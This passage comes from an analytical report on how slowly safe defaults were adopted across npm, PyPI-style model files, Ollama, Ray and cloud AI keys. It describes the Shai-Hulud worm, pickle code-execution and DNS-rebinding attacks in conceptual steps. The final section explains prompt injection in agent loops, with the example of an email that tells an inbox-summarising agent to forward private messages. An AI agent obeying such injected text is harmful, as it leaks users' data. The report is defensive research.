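A project that adopts trusted publishing may still allow manual publishing. An attacker with a maintainer's token or account can then bypass the automated job. Maintainers have some reason to keep manual publishing, since they often use it to release fixes for older versions. Trusted publishing also doesn't help if the attacker takes over the automated job itself, because the registry will accept whatever the job uploads.

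### Which practices go with better outcomes

Registries have published many figures on how many people use these safeguards, but few on how much they help. The largest study of security practices on npm, *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025), examined how projects write and maintain their code. It used Scorecard, an automated tool that rates code repositories from 0 to 10 on practices such as reviewing changes before accepting them. The study compared the ratings of about 145,000 packages with the number of known vulnerabilities in each project and its dependencies, and with how quickly the project's maintainers installed updates.

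In the study's revised version of August 2025, wider use of the practices was associated with 5.2 fewer vulnerabilities, and with maintainers replacing vulnerable dependencies 216.8 days sooner and installing updates in general 52.3 days sooner. The result for vulnerable dependencies is fragile. An earlier version, with almost the same number of packages, matched projects of similar size, age and popularity, and found that those with higher ratings took about 75 days longer to replace vulnerable dependencies.

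Four measures were most strongly linked to the outcomes: code review, active maintenance, pinning dependencies to specific versions, and rules that protect the main copy of the code from unapproved changes. In the earlier version, code review was associated with more known vulnerabilities, perhaps because reviewers find flaws that would otherwise stay hidden. The study compared projects at a single moment, so it can't show that the practices caused the differences, and well-funded teams may do everything better. Scorecard also doesn't check whether publishers use 2FA or whether developers block install scripts, and the researchers had to leave out its measure of automated publishing because there was no usable evidence for 97% of projects.

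Locking dependency versions is the easiest practice for package managers to turn on for everyone, which they can do by creating a lockfile automatically. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* found that this default increases lockfile use. Almost all projects in the Go language save a lockfile with their code, while almost no Gradle projects do. Gradle is a build tool used mainly for Java.

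## Package security after the Shai-Hulud worm, 2025 to 2026

In September 2025, a worm much like the one Saccone described in 2016 spread through npm. GitHub, npm's owner, tightened the rules for publishers that autumn, and in July 2026 npm stopped running install scripts by default. Over the same period, several tools began to wait a day or more before using a new release. This waiting period went from an option to a default in about a year or less.

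### How Shai-Hulud spread

The attackers took over some publishers' npm accounts and added an install script to their packages. According to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, the script looked for tokens and keys on each computer that installed one of the packages, sent them to the attackers, and posted them in a public GitHub repository named Shai-Hulud. It then logged in to npm as the victim, added its code to the victim's other packages, and published new versions of them.

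| | Saccone's worm, 2016 | Shai-Hulud, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First infection | A publisher installs an infected package | Attackers take over publishers' accounts |
| What starts it | An install script | An install script |
| How it gets permission to publish | The login that npm saved on the computer | Credentials it finds on the computer or build system |
| How it spreads | Adds an infected package as a dependency of the victim's others | Puts its code directly into the victim's other packages |
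| What else it steals | Nothing specified | GitHub tokens and keys for AWS, Azure and Google Cloud |

GitHub learned of the worm on 14 September 2025, removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of it. In 2016, the CERT Coordination Center thought such a worm could infect most of npm. Shai-Hulud infected a far smaller share of the registry, which receives over 30,000 packages a day.

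npm had said in 2016 that it would rely on a quick response, and the response probably did keep the first wave small. But a second wave followed, and Datadog reports that the security company GitGuardian found hundreds of cloud credentials in the data it leaked. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) puts the total for both waves and another attack, s1ngularity, at more than 1,300 npm packages.

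Two weeks after the first wave began, CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) again advised users to turn off install scripts where they could. Anyone who had followed that advice since 2016 would not have run the worm's script.

### Stricter rules for publishers

GitHub's first response, a plan dated 22 September 2025, covered only how people publish packages and did not change install scripts. Maintainers would be able to publish a new release only by using 2FA, a token that expired after seven days, or trusted publishing, which gives an automated job temporary credentials. The older "classic" tokens, which gave access to a whole account, would stop working.

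Gooding (2025) reported in *Package Maintainers Call for Improvements to GitHub's New npm Security Plan* that most maintainers who commented supported the plan's aim but found problems in the details. Wesley Todd pointed out that automated jobs still had no way to use 2FA, so teams that couldn't use trusted publishing would have to create a new token by hand every week. Trusted publishing worked only with GitHub's and GitLab's build services. Eric Cornelissen expected that people who had to replace tokens often would save time by giving each one too many permissions.

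Jordan Harband doubted that expiry dates would have prevented any real attack, because thieves mostly use tokens they have just stolen. That was true of Shai-Hulud, which automatically used stolen credentials to publish. A seven-day limit is more useful against someone who finds an old token in leaked data.

GitHub changed the plan within days. New tokens that can publish would expire after seven days by default, though maintainers could choose up to 90, according to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025). The default had previously been 30 days, with no maximum. On 5 November GitHub stopped issuing classic tokens and said it would cancel existing ones on 19 November (*npm security update*, 2025).

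GitHub had first promised that existing newer-style tokens would keep their expiry dates. In November it shortened those too, so that none that could publish would last beyond 3 February 2026. AWS had left old storage buckets unchanged, but GitHub's change took effect for existing tokens less than five months after the worm.

GitHub took longer to address the other objections. In April 2026 it extended trusted publishing to CircleCI, another build service. In May it added staged publishing, in which an automated job uploads a release and a maintainer approves it with 2FA before anyone can install it. Staged publishing is close to what Todd had asked for, but it is optional.

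Since November 2025, new npm tokens that can publish packages have required 2FA unless their creator selects an exemption meant for automated jobs. A thief with an exempt token could use it to create more tokens or add a maintainer, and so take over the account. GitHub has since blocked those actions, according to its *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*. Exempt tokens can still publish packages directly, but GitHub aims to end this in January 2027. npm first asked developers to use 2FA in October 2017, so closing this gap will have taken more than nine years even if GitHub meets that date.

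### Outside code in build jobs

Attackers can also steal publishing credentials from a project's build system without logging in to anyone's account. Open-source projects accept proposed changes from strangers, and many test them with GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. Some Actions jobs run with the project's own permissions and secrets. If such a job fetches and runs a stranger's code, that code can steal the secrets.

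The 2025 attack on Nx, a build tool, exploited a flaw of this general kind. In 2026 a bot called hackerbot-claw spent ten days looking for vulnerable jobs in major projects. Datadog, which was itself targeted, reports that the bot ran code in most of the targeted projects and took over one repository completely.

In June 2026 GitHub changed the standard step that jobs use to fetch code. In the situations attackers most often exploit, the step now refuses to fetch code from outsiders' copies of the project unless the owner deliberately allows it. GitHub also changed older versions of the step, so projects did not have to move to the newest version to get this protection. The refusal is therefore an enforced default for new and existing projects that use a corrected version.

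### What npm 12 blocks

GitHub announced in June 2026 that the next major version of npm would stop running install scripts by default. Warnings in npm 11.16 showed developers which of their packages the change would affect. Version 12 came out on 8 July (Gooding, 2026, *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*).

| Blocked unless the developer allows it | Still works |
|---|---|
| Install scripts in dependencies | The project's own scripts |
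| Automatic compiling of a dependency's code | Scripts the developer has approved |
| Dependencies fetched from a Git repository | Dependencies in local files and folders, though npm blocks some of their scripts |
| Dependencies fetched from other web addresses | A package's main code, when an application uses it |

npm used to compile any package that contained a certain build file, even if the package had no install script. Attackers had begun to hide commands in that file, which scanners that checked only install scripts missed.

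The Git rule closes another gap. A dependency from a Git repository could include a settings file that made npm run a different program instead of Git, so the dependency's code could run even if the developer had followed the 2016 advice and turned install scripts off. GitHub first offered the block on Git dependencies on 18 February 2026. In *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026), GitHub urged developers to turn it on immediately but left it off by default to avoid breaking existing projects. The block became the default less than five months later.

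npm 12 skips an unapproved script, prints a warning and finishes the installation. Some packages then fail later, when the application tries to use code that npm never compiled. They include sharp, which processes images, and bcrypt, which protects stored passwords. A developer can approve such packages with one command, and npm records the choice in a file that the rest of the team can share. The approval tool lists the commands each package wants to run but does not show what they do, so a developer in a hurry may approve a malicious one.

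The default lag is ten years and three months, measured from the CERT Coordination Center's note of 26 March 2016 to npm 12. pnpm made the same change eighteen months before npm did.

Existing users get the new default only when they upgrade npm. Many developers use the copy of npm that comes with Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. In July the npm team hoped to add version 12 to Node 24 and 26, but that was the Node team's decision. If version 12 were not added, developers who rely on those bundled copies, including some who are new to npm, would keep the old behaviour. The default does not yet cover every user, so ten years and three months is a minimum for both lags.

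Gooding notes that almost all the worms and credential thieves on npm since late 2025 ran during installation, so the change blocks the most common method. It does not stop malicious code in the main part of a package. In September 2025 an attacker tricked one maintainer into giving up a password and published bad versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together are downloaded more than 2 billion times a week. The code replaced cryptocurrency addresses inside web applications and did not need an install script. Waiting before adopting a new release would have helped there.

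### Why a short wait helps

A new npm release is available worldwide within seconds, and automated tools may add it to thousands of projects before anyone examines it. But people usually find malicious versions of popular packages quickly, and the registry then removes them. The malicious chalk and debug releases lasted about two hours. In 2026, attackers compromised axios, a package with over 100 million weekly downloads, and people found the malicious versions in about three hours.

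A dependency cooldown makes a package manager or update tool ignore releases younger than a minimum age and use the newest one that is old enough. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites security engineer William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, in which eight malicious releases were available for less than a week.

The right length for the wait is less certain. JFrog's *N-Day Hijack* gives detection times for some incidents from 2021 and 2022, including cases where maintainers sabotaged their own packages. These times allow a rough comparison of different waits.

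| Minimum wait | Incidents it would have avoided |
|---|---|
| 1 day | ua-parser-js and coa, found within hours |
| 3 days | Also colors and faker, found after 2 days |
| 7 days | Also PyTorch, found after 5 days |
| 14 days | Also node-ipc, found after 8 days |

GitHub chose a three-day wait to avoid most short-lived attacks without holding back ordinary updates for long. JFrog, which sells a tool for enforcing such waits, recommended 14 days. The recorded attacks are too few to settle how long the wait should be, and they exclude malware that nobody has found. An attacker can also make malicious code stay inactive until the wait is over. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* acknowledges that waiting does little against such hidden backdoors or against a compromised build system.

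### When the advice to wait began

Tools that propose dependency updates were delaying new releases before anyone gave security as the reason. In August 2017, Renovate began to mark releases less than 24 hours old as pending. Arkins (2017), in *unpublish-safe status check*, explained that publishers could still withdraw such a release, which would break any project that had adopted it. Depfu, a similar tool, added a delay in 2019 to reduce the number of updates developers had to review.

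The earliest clear security argument for delaying upgrades seems to be in *Snyk partners with the makers of Greenkeeper* (Berman and Mckean, March 2020). Their employer, the security company Snyk, would not propose any routine upgrade less than 21 days old, in case an attacker had taken over the maintainer's account. Customers could not change the wait, so Snyk enforced it in its own tool from the start.

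npm's developers were less convinced. In October 2022 a developer posting as limonte (2022) asked npm for a waiting period in *Ability to set minimum maturity (in days) of versions to upgrade*. Harband replied that if everyone waited, people would simply discover the problems later. The request was about accidental bugs as well as security. JFrog published its advice around autumn 2023, and in November 2025 Woodruff gave the practice its current name and argued that everyone should adopt it. Woodruff's case, which Willison (2025), in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, summarised, was that cooldowns stop most large attacks and cost almost nothing to set up.

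March 2020 is a defensible start date because Snyk had by then publicly recommended the delay as protection against hijacked accounts. But Snyk was describing its own product, whereas JFrog advised people in 2023 to wait with any tool. A range from 2020 to 2023 is therefore fairer than either date. Starting in November 2025 would ignore both companies and make the lag look very short.

### From option to default in about a year

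Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, began offering cooldowns on 1 July 2025, according to GitHub's *Dependabot supports configuration of a minimum package age* (2025). The package managers pnpm and Yarn added them in September, and Bun followed in October. In November, Renovate introduced a three-day wait for npm packages, but only for people using its "best practices" settings, according to jvt.me's *Building a more secure npm ecosystem with Mend Renovate* (2025).

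pnpm 11 made a one-day wait the default in April 2026. Dependabot followed with three days on 14 July, in GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

| Counting from | To pnpm 11 | To Dependabot's default |
|---|---|---|
| Snyk's security argument, March 2020 | About 6 years | 6 years 4 months |
| JFrog's general advice, around autumn 2023 | About 2½ years | Almost 3 years |
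| The same tool's own optional setting | About 7 months | Just over 1 year |

The default lag is about two and a half to six years for pnpm and three to six for Dependabot. The last step, from optional setting to default, was fast for both, but npm's option to turn off install scripts existed for more than ten years before it became the default.

Cooldowns were easier to introduce than script blocking because most projects keep working when the tool chooses an older version of a package, whereas blocking a script can leave the package unusable. Nesbitt also points out that npm and PyPI already published the time of each release, so tools could add cooldowns without changes to the registries. On npm, however, a tool has to download much larger files to see those times.

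Kochan, pnpm's lead maintainer, still met opposition to making the delay a default. Gooding (2025), in *pnpm 10.16 Adds New Setting for Delayed Dependency Updates*, quotes the developer Artem Zakharchenko, who expected users to complain to volunteer maintainers about bugs the maintainers had just fixed. Zakharchenko also thought a poll with fewer than 300 votes showed little about what developers wanted. pnpm replied that if the setting were optional, some people would keep downloading malware before the registry removed it. Both concerns are reasonable, and a one-day wait keeps the problem of delayed fixes small.

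The new defaults leave gaps. According to pnpm's release notes, its default mode still accepts a version less than a day old in some cases and adds it to a list of exceptions. Dependabot delays only the updates it proposes, so a developer who installs a package by hand may still get one published minutes earlier. npm has had its own delay setting since February 2026, but it is off by default, according to Robert's blog post on npm 12.

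Waiting to install new releases could also delay urgent fixes. Dependabot therefore proposes security updates immediately, and pnpm users can exempt packages they trust. These exceptions matter more now that AI models find software flaws quickly.

### Who finds the malware if everyone waits

Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait to install new releases depend on others to install the bad ones first and suffer the consequences. If everyone waited three days, nobody would notice a bad release until the fourth day.

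This problem is less serious because victims aren't the only people who find malware. GitHub scans every new npm version, and a person reviews the suspicious ones before GitHub acts. Security companies scan new releases too. None of them has to wait for the delay to end, so it gives them more time to find malware before a release reaches users. GitHub's advisory database listed over 6,500 malicious npm packages in the year to May 2026, or about 18 a day.

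The objection still has some force, because scanners miss things. Datadog warns that they recognise only the patterns they have been given, and that code that does nothing during installation takes longer to find. Users discover some attacks, as they did with the eslint-scope theft in 2018, and those discoveries will probably come later if most people wait. But different tools wait for different lengths of time, so some people will still install a release early.

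Paterson agrees that time for inspection is useful but would put the delay in the registry. Every upload would wait in a queue, where scanners and volunteers could examine it, and the registry would tell all of the package's maintainers that a release was coming. A maintainer who had not made the release could then stop it. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already holds most new packages for two to ten days before moving them from its "unstable" to its "testing" collection.

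A queue would protect everyone, including people who install packages by hand, so it would be closer to an enforced default than a setting in each tool. The registry would have to decide which urgent fixes could skip it. Paterson suggests charging companies for faster review while keeping automated checks compulsory. gem.coop, a small community server for Ruby packages, is testing an optional version with a 48-hour delay.

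### New releases and build keys in late 2026

Datadog's November 2026 study found that 60% of organisations were still running at least one dependency released less than 24 hours earlier, and that 21% of cloud applications contained such a dependency. Datadog collected the data in September, two months after npm 12 and Dependabot's new default.

The figure shows how many organisations could still receive a malicious release on its first day, but it is a poor test of the new defaults. An organisation counts if it has a single recent dependency, even if its other updates now wait. Some of those dependencies may be security fixes, which Dependabot deliberately does not delay. Another Datadog report put the figure at about half in February 2026, but the two studies may have covered different organisations, so the difference does not show that first-day adoption became more common. A better test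 would compare the age of releases when Dependabot users adopted them, before and after 14 July.

The same study also measured keyless build pipelines, another safeguard against malware like Shai-Hulud. A build pipeline is a series of automated jobs that test code and put it into service, and it often needs access to a company's cloud account. A keyless pipeline works like trusted publishing, with the cloud provider in place of the registry, so it stores no long-lived key for malware to steal.

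| Organisations using GitHub Actions with | Keyless only | Both | Long-lived keys only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Google Cloud | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| Azure | 5% | 52% | 43% |

On AWS, the share of organisations using only keyless access rose from 37% in 2024 to 45% in 2025 and 54% in 2026. If it kept rising by nine points a year, it would reach 100% in about five more years. On Azure, more than half of organisations have adopted keyless access for some pipelines but still use long-lived keys that malware could steal (middle column).

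## AI model files and AI servers, 2019 to 2026

Developers download AI models much as they download packages, and a model file can also run code on the computer that opens it. PyTorch, the main software for building models, has blocked most such code by default since January 2025. Servers that run models have changed more slowly. Ollama, one of the most widely used, still required no login in November 2026. Ray, which spreads AI work across many machines, had no built-in login until November 2025.

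### How a model file can run code

A trained model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers share a model by saving its weights to a file and uploading it, often to Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. Many of these files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving almost any object.

A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries them out when it loads the file. Some instructions can fetch almost any Python function and call it. Legitimate models need this, for example to call a function that reads the weights, but an attacker can use it too:

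1. The attacker takes a working model and adds two instructions at the front of its file. The first fetches a function that passes commands to the operating system, and the second calls it with a command, such as one that sends saved passwords to the attacker.
2. The attacker publishes the altered file.
3. A developer loads it, and the command runs with the developer's permissions.
4. The remaining instructions rebuild the model as usual, so the developer may notice nothing.

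*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found files on Hugging Face that stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control. The danger has been public knowledge since 2011.

The problem with model files resembles npm's problem with install scripts, but it is easier to solve. Packages have to contain code to be useful, so npm could block only the code that ran during installation. Model weights are numbers, so a file that stores them does not need to run any code.

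### Safetensors and the restricted loader

Hugging Face released a format based on that idea, safetensors, in September 2022. The file starts with the length of its header. The header lists the name and type of each table of numbers, and the numbers follow. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so loading the file cannot call one. However, the file cannot hold the model's structure, so the developer has to get that from separate code.

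PyTorch took another approach because millions of pickle files already existed. Version 1.13, released in late 2022, added an optional loader that still reads pickle but allows only a short list of functions needed to rebuild tables of numbers. Loading fails if a file calls any other function, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe principle.

Scanners, by contrast, examine a file before anyone loads it and look mainly for functions known to be dangerous. According to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), they are the most widely deployed protection, and Hugging Face displays their warnings next to the files. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past leading scanners, one by using functions the scanners did not check for and the other by calling forbidden functions indirectly. Scanners also raise many false alarms. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) report that PickleScan,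 which Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Developers who see that many false alarms may start to ignore warnings, as Herley observed with certificate warnings.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Researchers publicise the danger of loading untrusted pickle files |
| September 2022 | Hugging Face releases safetensors |
| Late 2022 | PyTorch 1.13 offers the restricted loader as an option |
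| Mid-2024 | PyTorch 2.4 starts to warn that the default will change |
| January 2025 | PyTorch 2.6 makes the restricted loader the default |
| April 2026 | Safetensors joins the PyTorch Foundation |

PyTorch (2025) announced the new default on 29 January as an important security measure that would break some existing programs. The default lag is a little over two years if the release of the option in 2022 counts as advice to use it. Counting from 2011 would give almost fourteen years, but the early warnings described a danger and did not recommend this safeguard. After those warnings, the option took much longer to appear than it then took to become the default.

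Existing projects got the restricted loader only when they upgraded to version 2.6, just as pnpm's users got script blocking when they upgraded.

### What the new default broke

Files that contain only tables of numbers should load as before. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki warned that two other kinds of file would not. The first kind contains an entire model object, including its structure, which PyTorch already advised against saving. For these files, the post told developers to turn the restricted loader off. The second kind contains data from other libraries, such as NumPy, a package for numerical work. For these, an error message explains how to add the missing functions to the permitted list.

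Kellas and colleagues measured how often the restricted loader would fail. They could examine 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that was not on the loader's list of allowed functions. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

Some library maintainers responded by turning off the safer loader in their own code. Flair, a text-analysis library, did this because its models would not load otherwise. Someone who loads a Flair model therefore gets the old, unsafe behaviour without choosing it. PyTorch's setting is an enforced default, but the person who turns it off is often not the one at risk. npm 12 is better in this respect, because the team that installs a package decides whether its scripts may run.

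Kellas and colleagues built a tool, PickleBall, to make turning the loader off unnecessary. It analyses a library's source code to work out which functions that library's models legitimately need, and permits only those. In a test it loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and stopped all 84 malicious ones. About one harmless model in five still failed to load, so few maintainers would accept it as a default.

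The restricted loader has also had flaws. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a malicious file that could corrupt the computer's memory during restricted loading and possibly run code. The entry dates from 27 January 2026, a year after the loader became the default, and PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10. This attack is harder than adding two instructions to a pickle file, so the restricted loader is still a large improvement. Safetensors is safer because its loader has far less to interpret.

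### Old files on Hugging Face

Publishers have to choose safetensors themselves or let someone convert their files. In *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) followed 1,032 repositories that predated the format and were still active in 2024. Of the 418 updates that added safetensors files, 95.7% came from an automated Hugging Face tool that converts a model and sends the result to its owner for approval. Among repositories that converted, 98.7% also kept their old files.

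Keeping the old files avoids breaking programs that look for them, but those programs continue to load pickle. The study covered only older repositories, so these percentages show how existing repositories changed up to August 2024 and are weak evidence about new models.

Automatic conversion also reached only some of the models Hugging Face offered it for, because owners had accepted 13.9% of the tool's requests and left 83.5% open. They accepted 93% of the requests that Hugging Face's own staff had made. Anyone can ask the tool to convert any public model, so many owners received requests they had not initiated. Owners who discussed a request often wanted to check that the new file worked, and a few conversions had produced corrupted files or changed how the model behaved. In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer also showed that an attacker could hijack the tool, because it opened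 the old files with PyTorch's unsafe loader.

Newer figures suggest that most new models avoid pickle:

| | Kellas and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories counted | All with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025 | Those created between July 2025 and June 2026, with more than 1,000 monthly downloads |
| Number | 16,661 | 10,023 |
| Share with pickle files | 44.9% | 9.3% |

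The first study, which found a share of 44.9%, included old repositories, while the second, which found 9.3%, left them out. The difference is therefore not a one-year fall. Such a gap would appear if publishers changed their habits while old files stayed online. Some large publishers, including OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, still use pickle for new models. The most popular pickle file that Qin and colleagues found had 7.2 million downloads a month.

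Monthly downloads of repositories with pickle files rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. Of the 2.1 billion, about 1.7 billion were from repositories that also offered safetensors, and the count does not show which file people used. The other 400 million or so were from repositories that offered only pickle.

Hugging Face gave safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, which also oversees PyTorch, on 8 April 2026, three and a half years after the format's release. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026), two of the people behind the format call the move a step towards "using a safe serialization format everywhere by default", so the default lag for safetensors has not yet ended.

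### Ollama servers on the open internet

Ollama lets people run language models on their own computers. Other programs use the model by sending requests to Ollama, which does not require a password. A normal installation accepts requests only from the same computer. This design is reasonable for one person on one laptop, since a password would add a step and keep out few attackers.

The protection disappears once someone makes the server available to a network. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways this happens. Ollama's official package for Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, accepts outside connections if the user follows the standard instructions. Many tutorials also tell readers to change one setting to reach the model from another device. If no firewall blocks access, anyone on the internet can then use, delete or add models.

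Estimates of how many servers are exposed vary widely, mainly because some count a single day and others add up many months.

| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Addresses open on 14 February 2025 | 10,473 |
| Xu and colleagues | Addresses open on 13 February 2026 | 16,059 |
| Xu and colleagues | All addresses seen during that year | 152,137 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | All servers seen in 293 days | 175,108 |
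| Rapid7 | Servers found in a scan on 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |

The daily count is a better guide to current risk because about a quarter of the addresses that Xu and colleagues saw were open on only one day, and only about a tenth were open on 90 days or more. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, likewise found that a core of about 23,000 servers produced most of the activity. Rapid7's lower number may reflect a different search method, so it is not proof that exposure fell in 2026.

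Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 54.8% of these servers. On 3,091 servers, someone had left models whose names seemed to be markers, and some of the names included the server's own address. A marker proves that a stranger could change the server, but not that they did anything else with it. SentinelLABS notes that criminals can use such machines to write spam or phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity. Nearly half of the servers in its study had models that could call other software, a risk they share with servers that offer tools to AI agents.

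The problem extends beyond Ollama. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN counted 36,769 exposed addresses for AI systems, only 2% of which required visitors to log in.

Ollama's server is closed to the network until its owner opens it. That default is not enough if ordinary instructions lead people to open the server and nothing else then protects them, though Ollama's developers could argue, as Amazon did about S3 buckets, that it is already safe. Ollama could require a password whenever the server accepts outside connections and keep its present behaviour on a single computer. This would break programs that connect from other devices without a password, but it would not affect people who only use the model locally.

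A new default would reach existing servers slowly. Xu and colleagues checked, for five known security flaws, whether the servers running vulnerable versions had updated by the end of the study. At most 2.9% had done so at the same address. Many others had gone offline, and new servers had replaced them, some running versions that were already out of date. The most common version over the whole year dated from 2024.

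Cloud companies could act faster. The ten largest hosting providers accounted for almost 47% of all daily sightings, and several clouds offer ready-made Ollama installations. Xu and colleagues suggest that providers change those installations and alert customers whose servers are open.

### Ray and the trusted network

Ray runs its users' programs across a group of machines called a cluster, so it cannot reject every request that contains commands. Its developers instead expected users to keep it on a private network and treated everyone on that network as authorised. Red Hat, which sells a platform that includes Ray, notes that Ray's documentation makes whoever deploys it responsible for security. Red Hat's own product isolates Ray clusters by default.

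Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, wrote for Anyscale, the company behind Ray, that this arrangement was sufficient for trusted environments but "not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted deployments". A flaw that Ray's developers fixed that same month showed that it could fail on a private laptop too:

1. A developer runs Ray on a laptop that accepts no outside connections, and visits a malicious web page or sees a malicious advertisement.
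2. The page's code sends a request to Ray through the developer's browser, so the request comes from the laptop itself.
3. Browsers normally keep a page from one site away from other addresses. The attacker gets round this by changing the site's entry in the domain name system to point to the laptop, so the browser treats Ray as part of the same site.
4. Ray tried to reject requests from browsers by checking how they identified themselves, but Firefox and Safari let a page change that label.
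5. Ray runs the attacker's commands.

Ray accepted requests because of where they came from, as Amazon's metadata service did in the link-preview attack. Requiring a secret token that the web page could neither read nor guess would have stopped the attack on Ray.

Version 2.52, released on 26 November 2025, fixed the flaw and introduced such a token. Saglam's announcement said the token would be on by default, but users had to turn it on. VulnCheck, which catalogues security flaws, listed leaving it off by default as a separate vulnerability, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

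On 17 August 2026 CISA added the browser flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. It gave federal agencies three days to fix it, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026). The fix had been available for almost nine months, and Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, urged people who had not upgraded to do so and to turn on the token, which was still optional. Anyscale was by then working to make the token the default.

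Ray's documentation sets out the change in two steps.

| Version | Cluster that a script starts on one machine | Cluster that a user starts by command | Cluster of several machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.52 | Token off unless the user turns it on | Same | Same |
| 2.59 | On; Ray creates the token | On if a token already exists; otherwise Ray starts without one and prints a warning | The user has to set it up |
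| 2.61 | On | Ray will not start without a token | On |

The second step is harder because every machine in a cluster, and every program that connects to it, needs the same token. If the owner upgrades without distributing the token, the cluster will stop working. That is a good reason to start with single machines, where Ray can create the token itself. Since Ray 2.59 leaves out larger clusters, the default lag ends only with 2.61.

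In Ray 2.61, the token will be an enforced default. To run without it, the owner will have to turn it off on every machine and in every program that connects. But tokens do not expire, and Ray stores them unencrypted on disk, where malware such as Shai-Hulud could look for them. They also cross the network unencrypted unless the owner adds encryption.

### The database precedents

The makers of two popular databases, MongoDB and Elasticsearch, had faced the same problem years earlier. Many MongoDB servers accepted connections from any network without a password. Around the start of 2017, attackers erased the data on tens of thousands of them and left ransom notes, and within weeks they did the same to Elasticsearch servers. MongoDB 3.6, released late that year, accepted connections only from the machine it ran on unless the owner changed a setting.

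Elasticsearch already had that restriction, but its password protection was a paid extra until May 2019. Elastic, the company that makes it, turned passwords on by default in version 8.0, in February 2022. That was five years after the attacks and almost three years after the protection became free.

MongoDB's change gave it roughly the default that Ollama has now, and the Ollama counts show how easily owners undo that default. Elasticsearch is the better model because version 8.0 creates a password during setup, which protects new users without any planning on their part. Ray now creates its token in much the same way. If Ray's developers keep to their plan, they will have moved faster than Elastic did, although they could learn from the databases' experience.

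### Default keys for hosted AI services

Many companies pay a cloud provider for access to its AI models instead of running their own server. Datadog found that 23% of the Google Cloud customers in its sample did so in September 2026, as did 21% of AWS customers and 16% of Azure customers. Their programs can log in with a temporary credential or with a long-lived key, which is quicker to set up. A thief who copies the key can sell access to the models, and the provider bills the customer for the usage.

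When a customer sets up Foundry, Microsoft's AI service, Azure creates long-lived keys that work immediately, and 97% of the organisations in the sample keep this default. Customers of Google's Gemini and Amazon's Bedrock have to create a key themselves. Nearly half of the organisations that use Gemini have done so, but only 17% of those that use Bedrock.

Unlike the other two figures, the Azure figure counts organisations that have working keys, whether or not any program uses them. Some of the 97% may rely entirely on temporary credentials and have never looked at their keys. An unused key is less likely to leak because nobody has copied it into a program, but any developer with the right permissions can retrieve it later. The figure also doesn't show that 97% would have chosen to have keys, since most of them probably never considered the question.

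Like other access keys, the ones Microsoft creates for Foundry resources work without a second factor. Microsoft could stop creating them for new resources and leave existing keys alone, so programs already in use would keep working. Scripts that set up a resource and then immediately look up its key would fail, but Microsoft could warn their owners in advance, as Amazon did before it changed S3.

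## AI agents and the tools they connect to, 2024 to 2026

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as editing files, sending email or querying a database, and that chooses each step based on the last result. Many agents connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. Two years later, MCP servers still don't have to require a login, and coding agents vary widely in how well they protect the computers they run on. There is no complete fix yet for prompt injection, in which an agent treats text it reads as an instruction, so changing defaults could not eliminate that risk.

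### How an agent can follow the wrong instructions

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) sets out the loop that a typical agent runs:

1. The agent's software combines the user's request with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and notes from earlier sessions.
2. The model reads all of this and either answers or asks for a tool, such as a web search.
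3. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the text.
4. The model reads the longer text and chooses its next step, until it finishes the task or reaches a limit.

Step 3 makes prompt injection possible. The content of a web page or email goes into the same text as the user's request, and the model cannot reliably distinguish which parts it should follow. If someone asks an agent to summarise an inbox, one of the emails might contain an instruction to forward private messages, and the agent might follow it. The harm depends on what the agent has permission to do.

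The developer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, after others had shown that they could override a chatbot's instructions by typing new ones. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, in which the new instructions come from a web page or document. By August 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned organisations about the problem. These warnings did not recommend a particular setting, so they don't provide a recommendation date for any single safeguard, but they all came out more than a year before MCP.

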